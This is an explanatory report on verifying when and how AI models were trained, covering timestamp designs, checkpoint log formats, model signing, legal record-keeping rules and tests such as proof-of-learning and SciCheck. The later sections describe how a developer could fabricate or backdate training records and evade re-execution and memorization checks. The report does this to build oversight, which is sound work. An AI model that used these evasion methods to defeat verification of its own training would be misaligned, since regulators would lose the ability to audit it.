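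Those times can be wrong. The network accepts blocks dated up to two hours ahead, and a dishonest miner can date a block earlier than it should. Todd (2016), in *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps*, proposed a cautious way to read them. The verifier takes the latest time in *N* consecutive blocks, starting with the one that contains the stamp, and adds two hours to allow for honest mistakes:

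T = max(time of block x, …, time of block x + N − 1) + 2 hours

Backdating then fails if an honest miner produced even one of the *N* blocks. If dishonest miners have a share *q* of the mining power, the chance that they produced all *N* blocks is qᴺ. With a fifth of the power and six blocks, the chance is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. With half the power and seven blocks, it is 1 in 128. If dishonest miners have more than half the power, they can reject everyone else's blocks, and the method no longer works.

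Another participant in the discussion, Tom Harding, objected that dishonest miners could build a rival chain instead of winning *N* blocks in a row on the main one. Todd agreed that the formula assumes they won't spend money on blocks outside the main chain, but replied that a verifier with an up-to-date copy of the main chain would reject the rival blocks. A regulator should therefore use its own copy and not accept block headers from the developer.

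This method usually gives a date a few hours later than the true one, which hardly matters in a dispute about ten weeks of training. It can't establish the order of two checkpoints saved an hour apart, since the earlier request may end up in a later block, but the log already provides that order.

A log operator can combine designs, for example by having authorities in two countries stamp each tree head and also anchoring the tree head in Bitcoin. The authorities would give the time to the second, and Bitcoin would limit how far they could have backdated the tree head.

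### Adding an earliest date

All three designs show only the latest date a file could have been created. Many of the files in the Internet Archive, for example, were years old when Todd stamped them. Establishing an earliest date requires including unpredictable information, like the newspaper in the hostage photograph. The closing prices of several stocks are one example that Just mentions. A random beacon, a public service that publishes a new random number at fixed intervals, is more convenient. The hash of the latest Bitcoin block would also work, since miners can't know it in advance either.

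Suppose the beacon publishes a value *r* at noon on 27 February, and *h* is the hash of the developer's checkpoint. The developer joins the two values, hashes the result, and logs this new hash, H(h ‖ r), which is timestamped at 12:10. Nobody could have computed the entry without *r*, so the developer must have made it between noon and 12:10. The entry could be older if the beacon's operator had secretly given the developer *r* in advance. Including a Bitcoin block hash reduces this risk, because the developer would then need to know both values early.

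The ten minutes apply only to the entry, however, not to the weights. A developer can combine the hash of an October checkpoint with February's beacon value in an instant. Haber and Stornetta wrote in 1991 that if any amount of time can pass between creating a document and stamping it, no method can prove more than the latest date the document could have been created. They noted an exception for cases where the stamp is part of the act of creation, such as a telephone switch that needs linking information from the previous call before it can process the next one.

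A developer could build the beacon into training in a similar way. The random seed determines, among other things, the order in which the model receives its training examples. If the rules require the developer to derive each segment's seed from a beacon value published just before the segment begins, the weights at the end of the segment depend on that value. A verifier can repeat the segment with the prescribed seed and compare the result with the logged checkpoint. If the developer had actually trained the segment in October, it would have used a different seed, and the weights should differ by more than hardware noise can explain. The verifier needs to repeat the training because anyone can type a recent beacon value into an old settings file.

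A recent segment also doesn't prove that the whole model is recent. The developer could load a powerful model from October, train it for an hour with today's seed, and log the result. Almost all of the final model's ability would then date from October. To date the whole run, the developer would also have to generate the initial random weights from a beacon value. The verifier would then check the first segment and a sample of the later ones.

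### Two ways to lie about a pause

In the hypothetical pause from 1 March to 1 June, ordinary timestamps stop the developer from passing off a model from May as one from February. Beacon values in the training seeds would not prevent this on their own, because February's values remain public and the developer could use them in May.

Timestamps don't stop the developer from training a model in secret during the pause, logging its checkpoints in June, and passing it off as new. A developer could also hide how powerful its models already were when the pause began by holding back the best one and later announcing it as the product of a few weeks' training.

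Requiring June's beacon values in the training seeds exposes this lie, provided that somebody re-executes enough of the run. The developer could not have known those values in April, so it would have to train the model again. It would still know from the secret run which settings and data worked best, but it would lose the head start in computing time. Putting the values only in the log entries would not expose the lie, because the developer can add them to old checkpoints. A scheme to verify a pause therefore needs beacon values in the training itself as well as timestamps, which only stop new models from passing as old.

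### Keeping a stamp valid for years

A regulator may want to check a timestamp token long after the authority that issued it has replaced its keys. Under RFC 3161, if an authority retires an uncompromised key and records the reason, its earlier tokens stay valid. If it records no reason, verifiers must treat all of them as invalid. Keys also weaken as computers improve, so RFC 3161 recommends having old tokens stamped again. Suppose a second authority stamps a 2026 token in 2030, and a thief steals the first authority's key in 2033. The thief can make false tokens with 2026 dates, but none of them will have a genuine 2030 stamp from the second authority.

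Linked stamps and Bitcoin anchors avoid the problem of signing keys but still depend on hash functions. Haber and Stornetta noted that a broken hash function does more damage to timestamps than to payments. The break casts doubt on every earlier stamp but doesn't undo payments that a bank has already completed. The remedy is to stamp the file again with a stronger function before anyone breaks the old one.

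In their first paper, they mistakenly proposed renewing a certificate by stamping it alone. Bayer and colleagues corrected this a year later. The old certificate contains only the old hash of the file. If someone learns how to make a different file with the same hash, the certificate and any renewal of it will fit both files. The owner therefore has to stamp the file and the certificate together, so that the new hash covers the file's contents.

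Rehashing checkpoints means reading terabytes of weights again. The log's operator can't do this for the developer, because the log contains only hashes, and a developer that has deleted a checkpoint can't do it at all. With little extra work, developers can log two hashes of each checkpoint from the start, using functions of different design, such as SHA-256 and SHA-3. A forger would then need one false file that matched both hashes.

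Some weaknesses in a hash function matter less for dates than for other purposes. Todd made this point about SHA-1 in a blog post titled *SHA1 Is Broken, But It's Still Good Enough for OpenTimestamps*. The known attacks on SHA-1 let someone make two files with the same hash, but both files have to be prepared before the hash is stamped. Both therefore existed by the date on the stamp, although an attack called herding gets around this argument in some cases. SHA-1 is still a poor choice for checkpoints, because the developer could decide later which of the two files to reveal.

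SHA-256 still has no known weakness of this kind. The European Commission's 2025 rules for qualified stamps refer to the EU cybersecurity agency's published list for hash functions instead of prescribing a particular one. The list also governs how long a stamp made with each function should last. A developer that logs SHA-256 hashes today should keep its checkpoint files and watch the list, so that it can renew its stamps before they become unreliable.

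## What should be hashed and logged, and who does so today?

A timestamp commits the developer only to what it hashed. If a developer logs only the hash of its weights, it can decide later which data, code and settings to claim it used to train them. A useful entry therefore covers everything a verifier would need to repeat the training.

### A sample log entry

The format below is an illustration, not an existing standard. At each checkpoint, the developer fills in a record and keeps it private:

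```
step number            120,000
weights                3e91c05d...
optimizer state        a75d12f8...
code (salted)          0b6f88e1...
settings (salted)      d2240e97...
data order (salted)    94c7ab30...
preceding record       71f05a6c...
```

Everything except the step number is a hash. "Salted" means that the developer added a random string, called a salt, to the file before hashing it. The developer then hashes the whole record and sends the log a shorter public entry:

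```
developer              Example AI
run identifier         run 7
record hash            5c1be947...
signature              c60a2f7e...
```

The entry has no date, because the developer's own date would prove nothing. Log witnesses and timestamping services supply one.

Dating a checkpoint requires a hash of its weights. The optimizer state is easier to overlook because a finished model runs without it, but a developer that could choose this state later could make two unrelated checkpoints look consecutive. In one common training method, each step multiplies a weight's running average of past adjustments by 0.9, adds the latest gradient (a measure of how the error changes with the weight), and subtracts 0.01 times the result from the weight. Suppose the weight is 0.33, the gradient is 1 and the true average is 1. The new average is 1.9, and the weight moves to 0.311. A developer that needs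 the weight to reach 0.50 can claim that the old average was −20. The new average is then −17, and the weight moves to 0.50. If the optimizer state has to be logged at each checkpoint, the developer must invent the false average before logging it, and re-running the previous training segment would produce a different average.

The code, settings and data order describe the segment of training that ended at the checkpoint. If the record omits the hash of any of them, the developer can supply a false version later. It could remove pirated books from the list of training data, or omit the code for the stage that taught the model to recognise safety tests. Re-running the segment might still expose the change, but a verifier with the hashes could reject the false file immediately.

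The data order should have its own Merkle tree, with one entry per batch, so that the developer can open a single batch without revealing the others. Such a tree can prove that a document was in the training data but not that it was absent. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a more elaborate commitment that can prove either without revealing anything else about the data. A company accused of copying a novel could use it to show that the novel was not in the committed data. A checkpoint log would still need the ordinary tree to record the order, because the same documents in a different order produce different weights.

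The hash of the preceding record puts the checkpoints in sequence. Without it, a developer who did one training run on licensed data and another on pirated data could present the last checkpoint of the second run as a continuation of the first. The first record in a chain has no predecessor, so it should contain the hash of the initial random weights or, if the run continues an older model, the hash of that model's last record.

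The run identifier lets a monitor see which entries come from the same run. Without it, entries from one run could hide a gap in another. The step number shows how much training separates two checkpoints. If 2,000 steps normally take six hours, but two checkpoints 2,000 steps apart were logged two days apart, a verifier can ask what the chips were doing for the other 42 hours.

Without the developer's signature, a rival could submit junk entries in the developer's name, and the developer could disown a genuine entry by claiming a rival submitted it.

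### Hashing weights across thousands of chips

Because each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the one before, multiple processors can't share the work of computing one ordinary hash of a file. A large model in training is also too big for a single chip, so each chip holds only a piece of it. The solution is to hash the pieces separately and then hash the list of results.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, use this method in AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model, that is, to train an existing model further on the customer's data. The customer never sees the weights, so the cloud company sends hashes during the work and the customer can later have parts of it checked. AFTUNE hashes each tensor, which is one of the arrays of numbers that make up a model, in three steps:

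1. It lays the tensor out as one long row of numbers and cuts the row into *m* chunks of equal size, except that the last may be shorter.
2. The graphics chip hashes all the chunks at once, with a separate thread for each.
3. An ordinary processor joins the chunk hashes in order and hashes the result.

In symbols, with h₀ for the hash of the first chunk:

H(X) = H(h₀ ‖ h₁ ‖ … ‖ hₘ₋₁)

Programmers call this pattern map-reduce. Changing one number in any chunk changes that chunk's hash and therefore the final one. Jin and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 14 billion weights, during fine-tuning and while the models answered requests, but not while training a model from scratch. A frontier training run is far larger, but the method doesn't depend on the number of chunks.

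The chunk size needs some thought because it determines the number of hashes. AFTUNE used chunks of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers. A model with 405 billion weights would have almost 100 million chunks of 4,096, and their hashes would take up 3.2 gigabytes. Combining the hashes in stages, first within each tensor and then across tensors, avoids sending them all to one processor.

The order also has to stay the same, since H(h₀ ‖ h₁) and H(h₁ ‖ h₀) are different hashes. It should follow the model's structure, not the layout of the chips. Otherwise the hash would change whenever the developer moved the run from 1,000 chips to 800, even if every weight stayed the same. The record should also give each tensor's name and shape, because a 2×3 table and a 3×2 table can contain the same numbers in the same order.

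As an example, take a model with 405 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, and assume that one stream can hash one gigabyte per second:

- size of the weights: 405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB
- time on one stream: 810 seconds, or 13.5 minutes
- time on 1,000 streams: 0.81 GB each, so 0.81 seconds
- final list: 1,000 hashes × 32 bytes = 32,000 bytes, which takes about 0.00003 seconds

The optimizer state takes up more space than the weights. AdamW, a popular training method, keeps two numbers for every weight. If the developer stores these numbers at four bytes each, they take up 3,240 GB, and hashing the whole checkpoint takes about 68 minutes on one stream or four seconds on 1,000 parallel streams.

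Reading the data can take longer than hashing it. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed the 2,276 GB of public files for Llama 3.1 405B in 1,941 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about 1.2 GB per second for the whole machine. The same machine hashed the 30 GB of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B in about one second, because those files fitted in its memory, while the larger model's had to be read from disk. A developer can avoid most of this delay by hashing the weights while they are still in the chips' memory. It should then check that the saved file gives the same hash, since a copy damaged while being saved would be useless in an opening.

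### Why a released model may not match its log entry

Developers often convert a model before release. They may save it in another file format or quantize it, which means rounding the weights so that they take up less space. Both change the file's hash. Hashing the weight values instead of the file, as AFTUNE does, keeps the hash the same across file formats, but quantization still changes it because rounding changes the values.

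A regulator who hashes a released model may find no match in the log, even if the developer has been honest, because the released file may be a converted version of the logged checkpoint. The developer should log the converted version separately, with a link to the original checkpoint and a hash of the conversion program. The verifier can then repeat the conversion, which takes much less compute than repeating any training. If the program always rounds in the same way, the result should match the released file exactly.

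*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has a similar rule for signatures, under which a company must sign a model again after retraining, fine-tuning or quantizing it.

### What competitors could learn from the log

The weights need no salt while they remain secret, because nobody can guess them. Settings, code and lists of well-known datasets are easier to guess, so without salts, a developer that opens a record to prove the date of its weights might also reveal these.

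Each file needs its own salt. If all the files shared one, revealing it to verify the code would let others test guesses about the settings against their logged hash. The salts should have a fixed length, such as 32 bytes. If the length could vary, the developer could later claim that the first few bytes of a file were the end of the salt, and the same hash would fit two different files.

If the log contained the plain hash of a model's weights, anyone could hash the weights once the developer released them, find the matching entry and learn when training had ended. In the sample format, the public sees only the hash of the whole record, which also covers the unreleased optimizer state and the salted files.

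Salts don't hide the timing of entries. If entries for run 7 appear every six hours from 10 January to 4 April and then stop, a competitor can infer how long the run lasted and may guess that a release is coming. Irregular gaps might point to hardware failures, and new run identifiers would show how many large experiments the developer had started. The sample format keeps step numbers in the private record because publishing them would also show how fast the developer's machines were training.

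Logging at fixed times would hide most of this. A developer could collect each day's records in a private Merkle tree and log only the root, which would still date every checkpoint to within a day. Public monitors would see less, so the developer could give the full list of entries to a regulator to monitor instead.

### How companies sign released models

AI companies already have tools that could do much of this work, but they use them to protect people who download models. The most widely supported tool builds on Sigstore, a set of free services for signing software. In April 2025, Google announced the first stable version of a model-signing library developed with the chip company NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Signing a model with it works as follows:

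1. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder and puts the hashes in a list called a manifest.
2. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a newly made signing key. The certificate is typically valid for about ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the manifest with the key, which the publisher never needs again.
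5. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in Rekor, its public append-only log, and returns an inclusion proof.

Because the key is so short-lived, stealing it would be of little use. Meiklejohn and colleagues found that signing took about half a second, excluding the hashing, even for the largest model they tried. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) shows verification failing after one settings file is deleted from a signed model.

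Google argues that the public log rules out split views, so every user gets the same model. This is true only if witnesses or other readers compare the log's tree heads.

The tool also accepts ordinary keys and certificates in place of Sigstore's. According to Red Hat, only the Sigstore method adds the details of a log entry to the signature file. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) introduced the common file format, which also works with or without Sigstore. A model can therefore be signed without having an entry in any public log.

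Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company signs each model just before publication, and users check the signature against NVIDIA's own certificate. The signature shows who published the model but gives outsiders no independent date.

IBM has moved away from the public log. *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports IBM's claim that its Granite 4.0 models were the first to be both cryptographically signed and certified under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. According to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, users verify Granite 4.2 and earlier models through Sigstore, but from version 5.0 they use a certificate from DigiCert. IBM still calls model signing experimental.

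OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, that automatically signs each model when its author uploads it and records every signature in Sigstore's log. Publishers on Hugging Face, another popular model-sharing site, can sign their uploads with an older method, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 2% of models there had such signatures.

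### From signed releases to a training history

A signature on a release lets users check that a file is the one the company meant to publish. This requires only one log entry, made at release. A regulator checking a claimed pause needs entries made throughout training, including entries for models that the company never releases. Release signing also relies on the company's honesty, which the regulator can't take for granted.

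The guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI covers part of this. It recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and publication. It also describes three levels of maturity. At the first, a company signs the finished files. At the second, it links each model's signature to those of the models it came from, much as the sample record links to its predecessor. At the third, it adds signed statements about how it developed the model.

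Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* suggests building signing into training software, so that the usual command for saving a model would also sign it. If developers used this for every checkpoint, the log would contain something close to a training history, but the standard manifest would still lack the data order and the link to the preceding checkpoint. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add details such as training data sources and hardware. Sigstore leaves reliable records of the training process itself for later.

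No leading commercial developer appears to publish hashes of its intermediate checkpoints or unreleased models. Anthropic's ledger of software flaws shows that a large AI company can manage thousands of public commitments, but those commitments cover reports, not weights. AFTUNE, a research design, would require a cloud company to publish the hash of its secret base model before agreeing to fine-tune it for anyone, so that the company couldn't tamper with it for a particular customer. Cloud companies are not known to do this today.

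IBM has published more detailed documentation than most. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes machine-readable files about the models and datasets of Granite 4.0. These files are a first step towards an "AI bill of materials", a standard list of the data, weights and methods behind a model. Such a list can help a user check licences, but it doesn't replace hashes logged during training, because a company can write it afterwards.

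### What the law requires developers to keep

The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers to produce summaries, safety plans and reports. They don't appear to require developers to keep or timestamp a step-by-step training record.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to document general-purpose models, and the voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign the code agree to complete the documentation by the time they put a model on the market, update it when the model changes, and keep old versions until ten years after the model's market launch. The EU's AI Office can request information from these documents.

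The chapter also commits companies to protect this documentation from "unintended alterations". That covers accidents and perhaps intruders, but not a developer that deliberately rewrites its own records. The chapter encourages companies to follow established technical standards for keeping records secure. Publishing hashes would fit that advice, but the chapter doesn't require it. A separate chapter on safety covers further documentation for models that pose systemic risks.

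California's SB 53 focuses on safety planning. According to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), the law mainly requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and update it every year, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and protect whistleblowers. It also covers incident reporting. None of these duties would establish when a developer saved a checkpoint.

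New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final version borrows heavily from California's law, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that it covers the same models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes one record-keeping rule: developers may redact trade secrets and other sensitive details from the documents they publish, but must keep the full information for five years.

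That rule requires only that the developer keep the information. The developer could also publish a salted hash of the full document next to the redacted one. If the state asked for the full version four years later, it could then check that nobody had changed it. The salt would stop readers from testing guesses about a short redacted passage.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced an earlier text, also published by the Senate, that went further. The earlier text required developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. This duty covered tests but not training, and it relied on developers to keep honest records. The new version has a section on rulemaking authority, which might give the state a way to ask for more.

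The timing of these duties matters as much as their content to a regulator who wants to check a pause. The EU chapter's documentation duty applies when a company puts a model on the market, so it might never cover a model that a developer trained during a promised pause and used only internally.

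## How are backdated and fabricated training records caught?

A regulator who receives a training record can hash the files and compare them with the log in a few hours. This will expose a record the developer falsified after logging the hashes, but not one that was already false, since its files will still match the log.

Suppose a rule forbids training on code for attacking computer systems. A developer could try to get around it by training a model in May and dating the record to February, before the rule began, but the log would have no matching February entries.

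The developer could instead log the hash of an accurate training record in February, then edit the record in June to delete forty batches of attack code. The edited record would no longer match the logged hash. A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, since a failing disk can also damage a file, but the developer couldn't use the edited record as evidence.

Inventing a training run takes more planning. Suppose a developer secretly trains a forbidden model and needs an innocent explanation for the electricity. Every six hours, it takes the latest checkpoint of a permitted model, changes the weights slightly at random, and logs the result with a made-up list of training data. The logged hashes all match their checkpoints, and the dates are correct.

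The developer could also log a real run but omit some of the training data from the record. For example, it could mix attack code into the permitted text and list only the text. The checkpoints would be genuine, so a verifier who loads them would find working models that improve from one to the next.

The log alone is enough to catch a backdated or edited record. To catch an invented run or an incomplete list, a verifier has to check whether the recorded training could have produced the recorded weights.

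### Running a segment again

The most direct check is to repeat some of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes how to do this for a different purpose, which is to let the owner of a stolen model prove ownership. A thief has the finished weights but not the checkpoints that led to them, so the owner can win the dispute by showing how training produced the weights. The paper suggests timestamping this proof or publishing it in a public ledger, so that nobody can copy it and claim to have been first.

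The developer saves the weights every *k* steps and records the settings, the examples used at each step and a hash of those examples. The verifier then:

1. chooses a segment and loads its starting checkpoint;
2. obtains the training examples for that segment and checks them against their hashes;
3. runs the *k* steps again;
4. measures the distance between its own final weights and the recorded ones, and rejects the record if the distance exceeds a tolerance, δ.

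*SciCheck* divides this distance by the distance the weights moved during the segment, which makes the error easier to interpret:

error = distance(re-run end, recorded end) / distance(re-run end, start)

A toy model's four weights start a segment at 0.12, −0.80, 0.33 and 0.57. The verifier's re-run ends at 0.15, −0.84, 0.33 and 0.57, a distance of 0.05 from the start. If the recorded end differs from the re-run's only in the third weight, which is 0.331, the error is 0.001 / 0.05, or 2%. If the developer did no training and recorded the starting weights as the end, the error is 0.05 / 0.05, or 100%.

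The tolerance allows for hardware noise. Jia and colleagues measured this noise by training a small image classifier for 200 passes through 50,000 pictures, then repeating the run with the same starting weights, settings and data order. They expressed differences as a fraction of the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. The repeated run ended 0.955 of that distance from the original, so it was hardly closer than an independently trained model. When they restarted from the recorded weights at every step, the largest error was about 0.001.

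The noise builds up because each step starts from the slightly different weights that the previous step produced. A verifier therefore has to restart from a recorded checkpoint before the noise grows too large. Saving one checkpoint per pass through the data, which many developers did anyway, was often enough in these experiments. A software mode meant to remove the randomness was less useful, because it reduced the error for the whole run only to 0.569, slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

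The verifier also has to check where the run began. Otherwise a developer could load a finished model, train it for a few steps and claim that its random starting weights happened to be good. Jia and colleagues test whether the first checkpoint looks like random numbers from the distribution the developer named. Their smaller model failed this test after seven training steps on average, and a larger one failed after a single step. If a run continues from an older model, the developer has to provide the older model's record too.

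*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites two studies that found ways to make false proofs with little work, contrary to Jia and colleagues' earlier argument that forging a record would take at least as much work as training the model. One weakness of the original procedure is that a forger can predict which segments will be checked. To save effort, the verifier re-runs only the segments in which the weights changed most, on the theory that forgeries need large jumps. A forger can measure the same changes, train those segments honestly, and invent the rest.

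### Why the hashes must come before the draw

Choosing segments at random removes that advantage only if the developer has already committed to its checkpoints. Suppose the developer has invented a run of 100 segments and logged nothing, and the verifier asks for segment 37. The developer loads the invented starting checkpoint, trains for one segment and hands over the result as the original end checkpoint. The re-run matches, although the developer did only a hundredth of the training it claimed. If it had logged the hash of its invented end checkpoint before the verifier chose the segment, it would have had to hand over that file, and the re-run would not have matched.

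*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes a procedure of this kind. The developer puts the checkpoints and the data order into a hash tree and signs the root, and the verifier later chooses which segments of training to repeat. Berghoff insists that nobody should know the choice beforehand, because an adversary who knew it could alter the other segments without risk.

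If the random choice of segments is calculated from the record's own hash, anyone can repeat the calculation, but the developer can also change a salt and recalculate until the draw misses every invented segment. If a tenth of the segments were invented and the verifier checked ten, about one salt in three would produce such a draw. Using a beacon value published after the log entry prevents this, provided that the developer hasn't logged several versions of the run to choose from.

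Berghoff also describes a way to hide extra training inside a single segment. The developer reports 1,000 steps but runs 5,000, spending the other 4,000 on forbidden data. Only re-running that segment proves the report false. The verifier could favour segments in which the weights moved unusually far, but the developer might alter the neighbouring checkpoints to spread the movement out. That would make the neighbouring segments false too, so a random draw would be more likely to include a false one. Dated log entries also help, because 4,000 extra steps take time unless the developer adds chips.

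### What a model remembers about its training data

Re-running training takes a lot of compute, so a verifier can re-run only some segments. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a test that would take less compute and cover every segment. They trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model, on web text for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps to give 18 segments.

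Their test relies on the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just seen. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define memorization as:

M(d, W) = average error on held-out examples − error on d

Memorization of an example *d* is the model's average error on held-out examples, which the developer set aside and never trained on, minus its error on *d*. If those errors are 3.2 and 3.0, the memorization is 0.2. On average, memorization was highest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the example, and then faded. A verifier can therefore take 1% of the examples listed for a segment and check whether memorization peaks at the right checkpoint.

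Choi and colleagues tried the test on four kinds of forgery. In one, called a gluing attack, the developer joins the beginning of one run to the end of another, which hides whatever the second run learned before the join. The researchers switched runs after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data listed before it.

An interpolation attack disguises the jump. The developer invents checkpoints between the two ends by averaging them in different proportions:

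W = aW_B + (1 − a)W_A

With *a* at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, one large jump becomes four smaller ones. Choi and colleagues also chose the proportions so that the model's error fell as smoothly as in real training. But nobody had trained these checkpoints on the listed data, so the memorization peaks were missing.

In a data-subtraction attack, the developer lists training examples that it never used. The verifier measures how much memorization of each example rose during the segment, and finds the level that 10% of held-out examples fall below. Very few examples fall below that level if the model has trained on them. If 5% of the listed examples do, the developer may have skipped up to half of them, because 5% is half of 10%. The estimate was accurate enough to distinguish an honest segment from one in which the developer had skipped 5% of the data, but it was much looser for the smallest model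 tested, which had 70 million weights. Because the estimate gives only an upper limit, a high value is a reason to re-run the segment but doesn't prove cheating.

Leaving training data off the reported list is a data-addition attack. The memorization test can't detect it because the verifier doesn't know what the extra examples were and so can't test the model on them. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% more data in the form of code to a single segment. The weights changed by a suspicious amount in that segment, and when they re-ran it with only the listed data, the result was clearly different from the recorded checkpoint. But a developer who adds a modest amount of data to a few segments would probably escape detection. The developer might also hide the change in the weights by temporarily training with smaller steps than it reports.

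The new tests use 1.3% as much computing as the training did. The verifier measures the model's error on four samples, each equal to 1% of the data: the listed examples before the segment, the same examples after it, other training examples chosen at random, and held-out examples. Measuring the error on an example takes about a third as much computing as training on it, so the total is 4 × 1% / 3. Re-running suspicious segments takes additional computing.

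These results come from models that are small by current standards. Memorization was clearer in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 1 billion weights, but it was weaker towards the end of training. Liu and Sharma repeated the comparison in 2026 and confirmed that the test does not reliably detect added data. Their own system repeats a random 1% of training steps, and it almost always detected added, removed and substituted data when the change was large enough to corrupt a model. The system depends on a disguised program that runs beside the training software, and they assume that the developer can't tamper with this program.

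### A random seed derived from the data

A more sophisticated forger can produce a false training history that passes re-execution. The forger chooses starting weights close to the finished model, or designs training examples that push the weights in the direction the forger needs at each step. The steps in the record are real, so a verifier who repeats them gets the recorded result, even though the model was not made that way.

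Choi and colleagues block this by taking the random choices away from the developer. It has to calculate the random seed from the training data:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and *r* is a random number that the developer picks so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data.

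A forger has to know the weights at step 5,000 to design an example that will push them in a certain direction at that step. But adding the example to the dataset changes the seed, which changes the initial weights and reshuffles all the data. The weights at step 5,000 are then different, and the example is unlikely to be used at that step anyway. Choi and colleagues know of no way to design examples that would work whatever the weights were, though they don't prove that it is impossible.

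The verifier can recalculate the seed from the hashes of the examples, without seeing the examples. The verifier then uses memorization again to check that the developer followed the resulting order. If the developer did, clearly more than half of a segment's examples will show a larger rise in memorization than the typical training example, compared with about half if the order is false. Adding a beacon value to the same seed would also establish the earliest date the run could have started.

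The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. The model's own attempts at its tasks become the training data, and they depend on the weights at the time, so nobody can hash them before training begins. Their protocol can handle data that arrives in large batches by calculating a new seed for each batch, but a developer using reinforcement learning could still generate many attempts and keep the ones that pushed the weights where it wanted. This limitation matters for checking pauses because the training that Anthropic halted in 2026 was reinforcement learning.

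*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a partial substitute. The developer adds every action and weight update to a chain of hashes. The verifier then replays the recorded actions in the practice environment and checks that they produce the recorded results and scores. This exposes invented scores but, according to the paper, doesn't certify the original training. A verifier could also hash the attempts as they happen and re-run the weight updates on them, which would expose invented checkpoints but not hand-picked attempts.

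### Testing fabricated runs with SciCheck

*SciCheck*, from November 2026, combines statistical tests with re-execution and measures how often each catches a fabricated run. Its authors, at Boise State and Gonzaga universities, wanted scientists to be able to check one another's models. Each researcher first posts a blueprint with the dataset, the design of the model and the settings. The run then goes as follows:

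1. The researcher divides training into segments of 50 steps and saves a checkpoint at the start of each.
2. At the end of each epoch, meaning one pass through the data, the researcher hashes that epoch's checkpoints into a Merkle tree and posts the root to a ledger.
3. A random value that did not exist before the root was posted determines which segments the verifier will check. The researcher keeps those and deletes the others.
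4. The verifier re-runs the chosen segments and compares the weights.

Deleting the other checkpoints reduces the researcher's storage by a factor of 5 to 17. The verifier also trains a reference model from the same blueprint. Repeating segments of this run shows how much noise to expect, and the tolerance is set from that. The reference run supplies normal values for a statistical detector, which looks for anything unusual in the gradients the researcher reports.

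The experiments used a classifier for particle-physics data, an image classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs, and a network that compresses and reconstructs handwritten digits. These models had between 100,000 and 500,000 weights, so the largest was about a millionth the size of a model with 405 billion. The team tried reversing some of the gradients, corrupting some of the training data, and fabricating part of the run. Re-execution caught every run with reversed gradients or corrupted data, because those changes affected every segment.

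To fabricate the last share *s* of a run, the forger trained normally up to that point and then stopped. It copied the missing statistics from the last genuine epoch, adding a little noise, and committed the last genuine checkpoint again for every remaining step.

The statistical detectors did little better than guessing on these runs. Given one fabricated run and one honest run, the best detector rated the fabricated one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is unsurprising, since the fabricated runs used real statistics from an earlier part of the same run. The detectors did better when the cheating changed the statistics. For example, reversing 30% of the gradient values should reduce a measure of how well they agree to 16% of its original value.

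Re-execution works on fabricated segments because the recorded weights don't move while the re-run weights do. The error is 100%, and the highest tolerance in the experiments was 84%. A fabricated run can therefore pass only if every segment the verifier draws is genuine. Each draw lands on a genuine segment with a probability of at most 1 − *s*, so with *k* draws:

P(pass) ≤ (1 − s)ᵏ

The team checked ten segments per run, with 45 fabricated runs for each kind of model and each level of fabrication:

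| Share fabricated | Predicted maximum pass rate | Measured pass rate, by kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The figure of 49% comes from the image classifier, for which 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of these, the draw missed every fabricated segment. In the other, the verifier drew the segment in which the forger had stopped training. The first 35 of its 50 steps were genuine, so the error was 58%, below the tolerance of 65%. The formula doesn't allow for partly genuine segments. This was a particular problem for the image classifier, because its calculations are noisy on graphics chips and its tolerance ranged from 5% to 84%. *SciCheck* also rejected 4.4% of honest image-classifier runs, but no other honest runs.

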